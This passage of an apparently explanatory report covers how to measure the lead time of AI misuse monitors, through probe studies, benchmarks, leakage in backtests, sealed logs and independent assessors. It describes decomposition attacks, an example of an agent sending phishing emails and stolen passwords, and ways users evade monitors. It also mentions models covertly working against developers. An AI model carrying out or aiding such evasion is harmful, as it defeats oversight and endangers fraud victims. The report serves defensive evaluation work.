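Schools and police forces faced this problem long before chatbots. Many teenagers say violent things but very few attack anyone, so a single remark predicts almost nothing. Threat assessors, who judge whether someone who has caused alarm is moving towards an attack, ask relatives, teachers and local police whether the person has a grievance, a target or access to weapons. Many cases end with counselling or regular contact rather than an arrest.

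OpenAI's reviewers had only the chats, while the RCMP had only its own past contacts with the shooter. A referral would have let the RCMP consider both, much as the Florida detectives compared chats with texts. Suppose that one in 1,000 people with chats like these goes on to attack someone, and that a worrying police record is 20 times as common among those who do as among those who don't. For a person with both, the risk rises to about one in 50. That is high enough to justify a visit, but for each attacker, the police would also read the private chats of about 49 people who would not go on to attack anyone.

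## Controlled tests of AI monitors, 2025–2026

Researchers who test a monitor in a laboratory can count its false alarms and misses, because they write or label every conversation themselves. Nobody outside OpenAI can do this for the accounts its software flagged or missed in June 2025. Laboratory researchers can also mark the exact word at which the harm begins, but few did until recently, and the usual measure of a monitor's quality does not depend on when it raises an alert.

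### What AUROC leaves out

That measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Testers often score a conversation by the highest score of any part of it. Suppose a monitor gives three harmful conversations 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and four harmless ones 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful conversation scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. The AUROC would be the same if the monitor gave its high scores only at the last message, after the user already had what he wanted.

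Hospitals have had this problem with real alarms. De Negri and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues of the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered a first test or treatment, it was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. The software was probably reacting in part to the doctors' suspicions. A misuse monitor with access to an account's earlier warnings could likewise be reacting in part to suspicions already raised.

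### Scoring alarms against the onset

De Negri and colleagues published a protocol called PREWARN in November 2026 that scores each alarm by when it comes. They tested it on the repetition loops mentioned at the start of this report, using three open models, Apertus, Llama and Mistral. Each model answered 3,630 prompts ten times.

The protocol first assigns an onset to every failure. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model, read each response that had hit the length limit and quoted the place where the loop began. The first token (a word or part of one) of that quotation became the onset. People then checked every such response in the test data. They agreed with at least 97% of the verdicts that a response was looping, but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. Ten of the 139 onsets for Apertus had been 380 to 1,250 tokens too late, so alarms raised mid-loop could have counted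 as warnings.

Next, the tester sets the monitor's threshold on separate data. De Negri and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy responses raised an alarm, and kept it fixed. They then ran the monitor on the test responses, recorded the first alarm in each, and compared it with the onset.

The last comparison is with a chance baseline of random alarms set to the same 5% false-alarm rate. These alarms are equally likely to fall anywhere in a response, so some will come before the loop by luck, and more will if loops tend to start late.

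Their main monitors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes). The table shows results for the simplest probe on each model. The percentages cover only looping responses that set off an alarm. The probes raised an alarm on nearly all looping responses, and random alarms went off on about a third.

| Model | Looping responses tested | Probe's first alarm came before the loop | Random alarm came before the loop | Median lead |
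|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 116 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens |
| Llama | 284 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens |
| Mistral | 315 | 26% | 17% | −108 tokens |

More elaborate probes, which read a partly retrained copy of the model, raised the median lead on Apertus to as much as 232 tokens. On Mistral, the best one still warned 44 tokens late. Six simpler rules, such as counting repeated phrases, warned either slightly more often than random alarms or less often, because text does not look repetitive until the repetition has begun.

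AUROC alone would have shown almost none of these differences. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a probe can read any of them. On Apertus, the AUROC stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read, but the probe flagged seven times as large a share of the last 256 tokens before the loop at the best layer as at the worst. At one layer, the simple probe with the best AUROC flagged less than a third as many of those tokens as the more elaborate probe.

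Even a monitor that gave random scores had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, because looping responses run to the 4,096-token limit and a longer response gives the monitor more chances to produce a high score. A misuse monitor's AUROC would be inflated in the same way if the harmful conversations in its test were longer than the harmless ones.

The warnings on Apertus and Llama are real, but there are reasons for caution. On programming and medical prompts, which the probes had not seen in training, the simple probe's share of early alarms fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. Loops on Apertus and Llama also tend to start after a healthy response would have ended, so the probes may partly be measuring length. The 172-token lead lasts about three and a half seconds at 50 tokens a second, which is long enough for software to stop the response but too short for a person to act.

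### If the failure were misuse

A loop is a malfunction rather than misuse, and De Negri and colleagues leave harmful content to future work. The protocol would carry over to misuse monitoring, but most of its inputs would be harder to obtain.

Two readers can usually agree on where a loop starts, but in the payroll case, harm could begin with the request for a login page, the first false email or the first theft, and only the request appears in the company's logs. A loop also arises inside the model, so the model's activations may contain signs of it in advance, whereas they contain no sign of a user's plan until the user types something revealing.

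Loops made up 3% to 9% of the responses in the main test, but dangerous accounts may be far rarer. If there were ten among 10 million, a 5% false-alarm rate would flag half a million harmless people. De Negri and colleagues suggest that testers of harmful-content monitors might set a fixed miss rate instead of a fixed false-alarm rate, since a miss can do more harm than a false alarm. That is sensible if the monitor only pauses a reply briefly, but if analysts have to read each flagged case, there could be more false alarms than they can handle.

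### A detector for cyber misuse

The Iris Cyber Probe, from Reflection AI, was tested on misuse itself. It reads the activations of the company's Beam model at every token and keeps a running memory of the conversation. Alfano and colleagues trained it on about a million labelled passages. An automated attacker produced many of the conversations, and a language model judged each passage by answering a series of questions about the company's cyber policy.

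When limited to flagging 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful test passages, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because the same judge labelled both its training passages and the test passages, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy to follow. With a 1% limit, the probe caught 65.0% and Kimi K3 caught 27.7%.

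These are detection figures. A passage counts as caught if the probe fires while Beam is reading or writing it, and by then the harmful request or the harmful help already exists. An appendix does record when the first alert came in each of the 2,828 harmful conversations:

| First alert | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first harmful passage | 279 | 10% |
| Within it | 1,586 | 56% |
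| After it | 795 | 28% |
| Never | 168 | 6% |

The 10% might be early warnings, but Alfano and colleagues did not compare them with random alarms. The labels are also in doubt, because the probe flagged 21% of the passages labeled harmless in harmful conversations, compared with 0.8% of passages in entirely harmless conversations. When the researchers read some of the flagged passages, many seemed to contain harm that the judge had missed. Some of the 279 early alerts were therefore probably on time, and some of the 1,586 alerts counted as within the first harmful passage may have been late.

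An alert within the first harmful passage can still prevent some harm, because the passage often includes the model's reasoning before the command it leads to. In the team's speed tests, the software also held back each token until its score arrived. Such an alert could stop Beam from handing over an attack tool, but it does not predict who will be attacked or when.

Google's published tests have even less to do with timing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work that informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini. The researchers choose and compare probes by a weighted mix of false-positive and false-negative rates on whole inputs. That measure is reasonable for a filter used to decide whether to answer a single request, but it can't show how long before an attack the filter would have flagged a user who returned over several weeks.

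### When an early flag counts as an error

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) marks where the harm begins and ends. Its roughly 6,200 conversations involve an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email. Some contain decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. In one, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and emails the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A monitor gets credit if its first flag falls between those points, so a flag at message 1 is too early and a flag at message 71 is too late.

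The table gives results for four monitors on decomposition attacks. All four use the same language model, and each may flag at most 10% of harmless conversations.

| What the monitor judges | AUROC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The combined intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
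| The agent's latest action, given the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations picked out of the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor with the highest AUROC raised its first flag within the window least often. Almost all the flags outside the window came too early. Pramod and colleagues read 21 of them and found that they often fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. Only one came before anything harmful had appeared in the conversation.

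An early warning system should flag preparations for misuse, as long as harmless users who take similar steps rarely trigger it. Such a flag counts as a mistake in the benchmark because the benchmark was built for deciding when to interrupt an agent, and an agent stopped at its first message would be useless.

The same question comes up when the agent refuses. In one set of conversations, the agent declined the first harmful request, but with most of the models tested, monitors focused on the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of the conversations. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent did nothing wrong. But a refused user may go elsewhere, as the fraudster in the payroll case did. Monitors of users and monitors of agents need different definitions of onset, and a score for one kind is weak evidence of how well the other performs.

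Other tests differ on which alarms count as timely. If an alarm comes one sentence before a model's output turns unsafe, a 2026 study by Kavumba and colleagues would count it as timely, while the developers of the safety model Qwen3Guard list such alarms separately and give them no credit, according to De Negri and colleagues. Itkin's study of invented facts counts an alarm before the onset as a miss. The Lyon and Ross River studies differed in the same way on early alarms.

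The percentages also depend on inexact harm windows. One language model wrote all the conversations in the benchmark and simulated the tools. Language models also marked where harm began in the decomposition attacks, and two that labelled the same 40 conversations chose the same message in 67.5% of them. Pramod and colleagues picked each monitor's threshold on the test data. When they set it on separate data, as PREWARN requires, the share of first flags inside the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

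### Monitors that know how the story ended

All these tests use conversations that last minutes or hours. To learn about harm that takes months, a company could wait for new attacks or run its current monitor on last year's logs. Running a simple detector on old logs requires little more than vintage data. But if the monitor is a language model, its training data may include reports of the attack. For example, a model trained in the summer may recognise the payroll firm in the fraudster's March chats from the newspaper story of 20 April.

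Most of the evidence on this comes from forecasting, where researchers ask models about past events as if they were still in the future. They usually grade the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious fix, telling the model to ignore what it learned later, on nine models and 477 questions. The models did much better on questions whose answers they could have read in training than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of the difference.

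The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions, which resolved in the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, whose training data stopped in September 2024, scored 0.204, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which has a later cutoff, scored 0.136. The two were about equally good on questions whose answers neither could have known.

Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal whether it used knowledge of later events that it was supposed to ignore. Models trained to reason at length avoided mentioning later events in 98.8% of their answers, more often than other models, yet they benefited more from that knowledge. A company that publishes its monitor's explanations has therefore not shown that the monitor would have raised the alarm at the time, even if the explanations never mention later events.

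Choosing only events after the model's stated training cutoff helps, but the stated date may be wrong. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November, and it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers in October had discussed a visit. It is safer to use only events after the model's release date.

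### Searches and questions that give the answer away

A monitor with web search can also learn the outcome online, so testers usually restrict the search to pages from before a chosen date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this restriction with 393 forecasting questions and tens of thousands of pages.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
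|---|---|---|
| Questions with at least one page containing a major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages had changed since publication. A search limited to before November 2021 returned a missile database from 2017 that listed launches up to 2023. Other pages showed current headlines beside an old article. One page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Even the absence of an event can reveal an outcome, as when a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 without a war and the question is whether there would be one by 2024.

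The model El Lahib and colleagues tested had a Brier score of 0.242 with clean pages, about the same as with no search, and 0.108 with pages that contained a major leak or the answer itself. They ran this comparison only on questions where at least one page gave the answer away, so leaks would distort the average score less in an ordinary backtest.

The search engine can also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, a year before most people outside China had heard of it.

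The choice of questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. Anyone who sees it in a 2025 test can work out that the answer is no, because the testers already know the answer and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known data set, and 10% in another, had this flaw.

Questions written from later news reports can reveal their answers through their wording. One set asked whether someone would find a body in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers scored over 80% on such questions by picking up on how they were written. A misuse test has the same flaw if its questions are written from known frauds, such as whether each account was planning to defraud a payroll company.

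### Measuring the leak

Many researchers look for leaks by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can mislead in both directions. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an answer, yet four did significantly better on the older half. Training data is more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later periods, so scores can fall over time without a leak. A model that does equally well on old and new questions may still have a leak.

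They also worked out why a model's faint memory of an event distorts its score so much. Suppose a model with no memory of the event would have given it a 40% chance, and the event happened. The Brier score is 0.36. If half-remembered news moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, three-quarters of the way to a perfect score of 0. In general, moving a fraction w of the way to certainty gives a share w(2 − w) of the possible improvement.

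To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie deliberately leaked outcomes into a model's training data, much as epidemiologists add simulated outbreaks to surveillance data. They trained two copies of the model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated how events had turned out. That copy's Brier score advantage over the other rose from zero on questions with no planted documents to 0.063 on questions with 64 each. The advantage was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth.

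An outside reference, such as a reliable cutoff date or a second model that can't have seen the answers, can separate leaks from skill. The cutoff date helps because legitimate knowledge fades gradually, while memorised answers stop abruptly. Using such references, Zhang and Stadie found a sudden drop in GPT-5.5's performance at its own cutoff in December 2025. Five other models had looked suspicious in the simple before-and-after comparison but showed no significant leak, although the tests could have missed a small one.

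### Closing the leaks

Some remedies check the model's written reasoning for leaked information. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split a forecast's reasoning into individual claims, date each claim, and weight it by its influence on the forecast. When models used date-filtered search on questions they could not have memorised, 16.7% to 18.5% of the weighted reasoning still came from after the cutoff. Checking every claim and redoing forecasts that contained claims from after the cutoff cut leakage by 83% to 89% on older questions, and accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

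*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) trains the model to avoid citing facts from after the prediction date. The model makes several attempts at each question. If any attempt cites such a fact, the training rewards only the removal of these facts, and accuracy counts only once no attempt cites one. This reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7% on three prediction tasks.

I would not rely on either method alone for a misuse monitor, because both measure only the claims a model states. Li and colleagues found that a model can use later facts without stating them in its reasoning.

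Other remedies control what the model can look up. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a language model that filters out later material before the forecaster sees it. This filter has to recognise every leak, including indirect ones such as a war's absence from a timeline. A frozen archive is more secure. For *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) stored 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments with their exact times, and built search tools that return nothing written after a chosen moment. They tested nine models on 216 questions from the betting site Polymarket, and all the models were older than the events in the questions.

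When models could search only material from before the cutoff, search still improved the Brier scores of eight models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. It helped where people on Reddit had discussed the event in advance and hurt where they had only speculated. The size of the gain is open to doubt because Ye and colleagues kept only questions for which a language model, told the outcome, had found strong evidence in the archive. Its relevance to early warning is also open to doubt because they set the main test's cutoff at one day before each market closed.

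### A clean backtest of a misuse monitor

A clean backtest of the payroll case would need a model released before 2 March, when the first request was logged, and with no access to the live web. It would also need the logs as they stood each day, without the ban notice, the investigators' comments or anything else staff added later.

The testers would also have to choose the accounts without using the outcome, for example by taking every account that asked about payroll emails in March. Otherwise, the fraudster's inclusion in the test would reveal who he was. They would set the threshold using February's accounts. Someone who had not seen the alarms would determine when the fraud began, and the testers would run random alarms alongside the monitor.

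The older model is probably weaker than the one the company runs today, so the company could test both. If the new model finds the fraudster a week earlier, part of that week may come from skill and part from memory. Testing on accounts from after the new model's release would help separate the two effects.

Some cases are unsuitable however careful the testers are. Leaks are largest for events that were both surprising and widely reported, as were most of the attacks a company would want to cite. Any model trained after February 2026 was probably trained on a great deal of text about Tumbler Ridge. A fraud that newspapers never reported is a much better test, but the company has to learn from a bank or the police when the money went missing.

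## How an outsider could verify a lead time today

Even a clean backtest relies on logs the company kept and accounts it agreed to share. An outsider gets better evidence by agreeing on a test with the company now, having it record its alarms as they occur, and scoring them a year later. Suppose the company in the payroll case announces that its monitor gives at least a week's warning of payroll fraud.

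### Rules to settle before the first alarm

The announcement is too vague to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that AI developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them, as auditors do in other industries. The proposal was written with models that subvert their developers in mind, but the approach suits lead times too. A testable version of the payroll claim is that the monitor raises an alarm at least seven days before the first theft in at least half of payroll frauds, while flagging no more than one harmless account in 1,000.

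The company and the tester then publish the remaining rules, before anyone knows a result that might tempt them to change one.

| Rule | Payroll example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Every theft above $10,000 from payroll firms' clients that banks record in the next 12 months | Leaving out the frauds that the monitor missed |
| Reference event | The first money leaves an account | Counting to the news story |
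| Alarm | The first log entry that names an account and asks for a review | Counting from the first weak sign |
| Window | The alarm comes no more than 60 days before the theft | Crediting an old alarm about something else |
| Threshold | At most one harmless account in 1,000 flagged, set on last quarter's accounts | Buying lead time with false alarms |
| Comparators | Random alarms, and a rule that flags every request for a login page | Taking credit for luck or for the obvious |
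| End date | 12 months after the start | Stopping while the monitor is ahead |

De Negri and colleagues fix the threshold the same way in their laboratory protocol. The simple login-page rule is the baseline, as copying last week's figure was for flu. If the rule gives six days' warning and the monitor gives seven, the monitor has added one day.

Some of the thieves will never have used the company's assistant, so the monitor can't have caught them. A payroll firm deciding how far to rely on the warnings still needs to know how many such thieves there are. The tester should therefore report sensitivity both for all thefts and for only those that the police or a bank traced to one of the company's users.

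### Sealing the log

The company has to show later that an alarm existed on a certain date. It can't publish the alarm itself, because that could expose an innocent user or alert a guilty one, but it can publish a cryptographic hash of the alarm instead. A hash function, such as SHA-256, turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-256 string, or to make a second file with the same string.

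On 9 March the company writes the alarm into a file, with the account number, the suspected plan, the date and a long random number. It calculates the file's hash and publishes only that, for example in a newspaper advertisement. In April it gives the file to the tester, who calculates the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file existed when the newspaper came out and nobody has altered it since. Alarms are short and predictable, so without the random number anyone could work out the alarm by hashing "account 1, payroll fraud", then "account 2, payroll fraud", and so on until a hash matched.

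A matching hash doesn't show what is in the files the company keeps closed, so the company could seal 100 contradictory alarms and open only the one that came true. To prevent this, the company hashes each alarm separately every evening, puts the hashes in a list, and publishes the hash of the list, even on days with no alarms. When it opens an alarm, it also hands over that day's list, which shows how many alarms there were without revealing what they said. If each list includes the hash published the day before, the company can't later remove or add a day.

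At the end of the year the tester opens everything, and any alarm that the company can't open counts as false. A more lenient rule would let the company delete its mistakes, though this one may seem harsh if the company deleted a file at a user's request.

The seal shows the latest date on which someone could have written the alarm, so the tester has to compare that date with the onset rather than with the first news report. If a bank phones the company on 23 March, the day of the first theft, the company could seal an alarm that evening and still be four weeks ahead of the newspapers. The alarm also has to be specific, since "a financial firm may face an attack" would fit almost any year. The company should also seal records of the end of the review, the ban and the call to the payroll firm, because these later steps determine the usable lead.

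### When the monitor or the product changes

A year's record describes one monitor watching one product. When either changes, the company starts a new record and publishes the old one. Otherwise it could replace the monitor after every bad quarter and report only the good quarters.

Under this rule, if the company updates its monitor every month and one fraud happens a month, each version faces only one fraud, which is too few to distinguish any result from luck. The company can instead freeze a copy of the monitor and run it beside the current one for the whole year, sending the copy's alarms only to the sealed log. This produces a full year's record, but for a monitor that is by then a year out of date.

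The company can't freeze the assistant, because customers want the new features. After each update, the tester can rerun the frozen monitor on accounts that reviewers have cleared as harmless. If the false-alarm rate stays within limits set in advance, the tester can keep adding to the same track record. The tester can also pool results from several versions of the monitor, as long as abandoned versions are included. The pooled figure measures how well the company runs monitors in general, and is weaker evidence about the current one.

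### How much could be luck

Some alarms warn of a kind of harm rather than flag an account. Suppose the company warns that payroll firms in one region face fraud, and the rules count an alarm as right if a fraud follows there within 30 days. Three alarms a year with windows that don't overlap cover 90 of the 365 days, so alarms on random dates would precede about 25% of frauds, which is the chance baseline.

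During the test year 12 frauds happen, and an alarm preceded eight of them. The probability that random alarms would precede exactly k of the 12 is

C(12, k) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k frauds out of 12. Adding up the results for k = 8 to 12 gives about 0.3%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The same success rate means much less with fewer frauds.

| Frauds preceded by an alarm | Probability that luck does at least as well |
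|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 16% |
| 4 of 6 | 4% |
| 8 of 12 | 0.3% |

The calculation assumes that the frauds are independent. If three gangs each robbed four firms in the same week, an alarm that preceded one of a gang's frauds probably preceded the other three. Eight of 12 frauds then amounts to two of three gangs, and the probability is 16% again. The tester should count campaigns, not victims. The company also has to say at the start which monitors it is entering in the test. If it secretly ran 50 worthless ones, there would be a 13% chance that at least one of them scored eight of 12.

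Luck is a much smaller problem when an alarm identifies a specific account. A monitor that flagged one account in 1,000 at random would catch two out of three given fraudsters about three times in a million. A monitor that catches two out of three at that flag rate is easily better than random alarms, so the login-page rule is the comparison that matters.

The tester then reports the median usable lead over all 12 frauds, counting the four misses as no warning. This median is the average of the second and third shortest leads among the other eight, so a few very early alarms can't raise it.

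### Estimating the misses

The banks' list shows which recorded frauds the monitor missed, but many harms have no such list. Without one, the tester can have reviewers read a random sample of unflagged accounts. If the company has a million unflagged accounts and reviewers find five fraudsters in a sample of 5,000, there are probably about 1,000 in all. Because five is a small count, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 300 to 2,300. The tester gets a more precise estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily from accounts that scored just below the threshold and correcting for that in the total.

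Random audits don't work for rare harms. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, the monitor missed one of ten dangerous people. Reviewers who read 5,000 random accounts would almost certainly not find that person, and finding nobody would show only that the monitor had probably missed fewer than 6,000 dangerous people.

They also fail when reviewers have the same blind spots as the monitor. A careful fraudster's messages may look innocent to both, and a virologist's chats may not reveal what the work is for. The reviewers also read the conversations of 5,000 people, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Kovacs describes an Anthropic safeguard for business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not retain. The data stays in the customer's own cloud, which protects confidentiality, but an auditor would presumably need each customer's permission to draw a sample.

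Planted cases avoid the privacy problem. Hired testers open accounts and follow scripts based on court records of real frauds, and the company's analysts don't know which accounts are theirs. If the monitor flags 40 of 50 planted accounts, its sensitivity to these scripts is 80%, with a likely range of about 66% to 90%. The script fixes the date of the first false email, so the lead time can be measured exactly. If the payroll firm has agreed to take part, the tester can also let the alarm be handled as usual and count the days until someone phones the firm. But planted cases cover only the methods the scriptwriters thought of, and the test is invalid if analysts can recognise the accounts, for example because all 50 opened in the same week.

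A third estimate comes from the overlap between two companies' lists of hostile actors. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one AI company finds 40 hostile actors and another finds 30, with 12 on both lists. The first company found 12 of the second's 30, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the actors, there are 40 / 0.4 = 100 in total. Together the two companies found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, which leaves about 42 that neither found.

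With an overlap of only 12, chance alone could put the total anywhere from about 70 to 140. The method also assumes that every actor used both companies' models, that all were equally easy to find, and that the companies searched independently. The last assumption is often false. For example, OpenAI told Anthropic about the Kenyan operator. If six of the 12 shared names came from such tips, the second company found only 24 actors by itself, six of which the first had also found. The estimate becomes 40 × 24 / 6 = 160 actors, of whom both companies missed 102.

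Actors who are easy for both companies to find also increase the overlap, which makes the estimated total too small. Actors who prefer one company to the other reduce the overlap, which makes the estimate too large. People who run open models on their own computers are in neither company's data, so the estimate leaves them out.

### Plots that a ban interrupts

The hardest problem is that a company usually acts on its alarms. Suppose it bans 100 accounts in a year and hears of no fraud by their owners. Its log is consistent with 100 prevented frauds and with 100 false alarms, so the alarms' predictive value could be anything from zero to 100%. These alarms also have no lead time, because there is no first theft to count back from.

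Acting on alarms also distorts the lead times that can still be measured. If the monitor flags half the fraudsters three weeks ahead and the other half two days ahead, the company may stop everyone in the early group and nobody in the late one. The record would then contain only two-day lead times, making the monitor look much worse than it is.

The cleanest solution is silent running, in which the monitor records warnings in the sealed log and nobody acts on them, so every plan runs its course. This is indefensible for threats to kill someone, and even for fraud it means letting people lose their savings to test software. It is also legally dangerous, since the Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI for failing to act on what its staff had seen.

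A milder version runs a new monitor silently beside the old one. The company still acts on the old monitor's alarms, so no victim is worse off than they would be without the new monitor. When a fraud gets past the old monitor, the tester checks whether the new one had flagged it. But this record leaves out every fraudster whom both monitors flagged and the company stopped, and those were probably the easiest to catch early. Staff also can't have access to the silent alarms, because anyone who read one would have a duty to act. Keeping staff unaware may put the company in a better legal position than letting them know and wait, but its customers might not see much difference.

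A fairer test is possible when a company has too few analysts to review every alarm. If the monitor raises 10,000 alarms and analysts have time for half, 5,000 will go unread anyway, and the company can choose them by lottery. Suppose banks later report fraud by 300 of the 5,000 accounts whose alarms went unread and 100 of the 5,000 whose alarms were reviewed. Then 6% of the alarms lead to a recorded fraud when nobody acts, and reviews prevent about two-thirds of those frauds. The tester can also calculate lead times from the dates of the 300 frauds. Because a lottery could leave an obviously serious alarm unread, analysts should read the highest-scoring alarms first and draw lots only among the rest. The results then apply only to the alarms in the lottery.

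The tester can also measure lead time to an earlier event that someone else confirms. Suppose that on 11 March the payroll fraudster registers a web address that looks like the payroll firm's. The company that sold him the address has a dated record of the sale and knows nothing about the alarm of 9 March. The lead time to the registration is two days, and a ban on 12 March doesn't change it.

The rules have to name such events in advance, or the tester will be able to find one after almost any ban. The events also have to be rare among harmless people. If police search a flagged American's home, they learn little from finding a gun, because many harmless Americans own one. A list of pupils' names and a plan of the school would be much stronger evidence. Even then, some people who prepare an attack never carry it out, so finding preparations doesn't prove that an attack was prevented. Searching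 someone's home to test a monitor is also a serious intrusion.

Some banned people carry on elsewhere, which shows what they would have done without the ban. The payroll fraudster finished his preparations with another company's assistant, and the operator in Anthropic's chikungunya case was back within days. Suppose other companies recognise 30 of 100 banned people, and 12 of those 30 go on to commit fraud. Then at least 12% of the alarms were right. If the other 70 would have behaved the same way without the ban, the figure would be 40%. People who come back are probably more determined than people who give up, so 40% is more likely to be too high than too low. The tester should report the 70 cases as unseen rather than count them as correct or false alarms.

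To find the 30, the companies would have to exchange the names of people they only suspect. Someone banned by mistake at one company could then lose access everywhere. A neutral tester could match the lists and return only the totals. But if the second company recognised the fraudster and let him carry on so that the tester could see what happened, it would be running silently after all.

### People who know that someone is watching

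Fraudsters who know about a monitor can split a plan among several accounts, use stolen API keys or switch to an open model, and the careful ones will do so first.

This can make a failing monitor look better. In the first invented example, the monitor flagged 32 of 40 fraudsters, a sensitivity of 80%. Suppose the company publishes this result and 20 of the most careful fraudsters leave for open models. The next year the monitor flags 18 of the 20 who stayed. Its measured sensitivity has risen to 90%, while the share of all 40 that it catches has fallen to 45%.

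Harmless users adapt too. Novelists who have heard that a company passes chats to the police may stop asking its chatbot about guns, which would lower the false-alarm rate even though the monitor hasn't improved. A hostile group could also trigger alarms from throwaway accounts to keep the analysts busy while it works from another account.

The company can limit the damage by publishing the rules and the totals but showing the monitor's indicators only to the tester. Sealed logs help because a published hash doesn't reveal a log's contents. The people who write the planted cases should still know roughly how the monitor works, because a determined attacker will find out by trial and error. A lead time also needs a measurement date, because fraudsters can change their behavior even if the monitor and the assistant stay the same.

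### Who could run the test

The tester needs to be able to read the whole log, draw accounts at random and publish the result even if it is bad. Researchers who rely on company reports can do none of this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that assessors working inside a company can examine risks that depend on internal systems more deeply. A misuse monitor is one such system. AI companies began admitting embedded assessors in autumn 2026.

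On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes the terms. Six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR publishes its own findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say in public whether it thinks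 a redaction was justified.

These terms would allow a test of misuse monitoring, but METR has so far worked on other subjects. The arrangement encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, meaning the danger that the models themselves misbehave. The exception for customer data rightly protects individual users, but a company could stretch it to cover the date of each alarm and ban, which outsiders would need to recalculate a lead time. The exception should not affect totals and medians.

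METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, shows how redaction works in practice. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If a lead time were published on these terms, readers would have to rely largely on METR's word. That is still much better than relying on the company's word alone, because METR saw the evidence and the company couldn't veto its main conclusions.

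OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and, by preliminary agreement, its monitors |
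| Transluce | Whether internal tests pick up deception, manipulation and cheating on scored tasks |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the models' internal workings |

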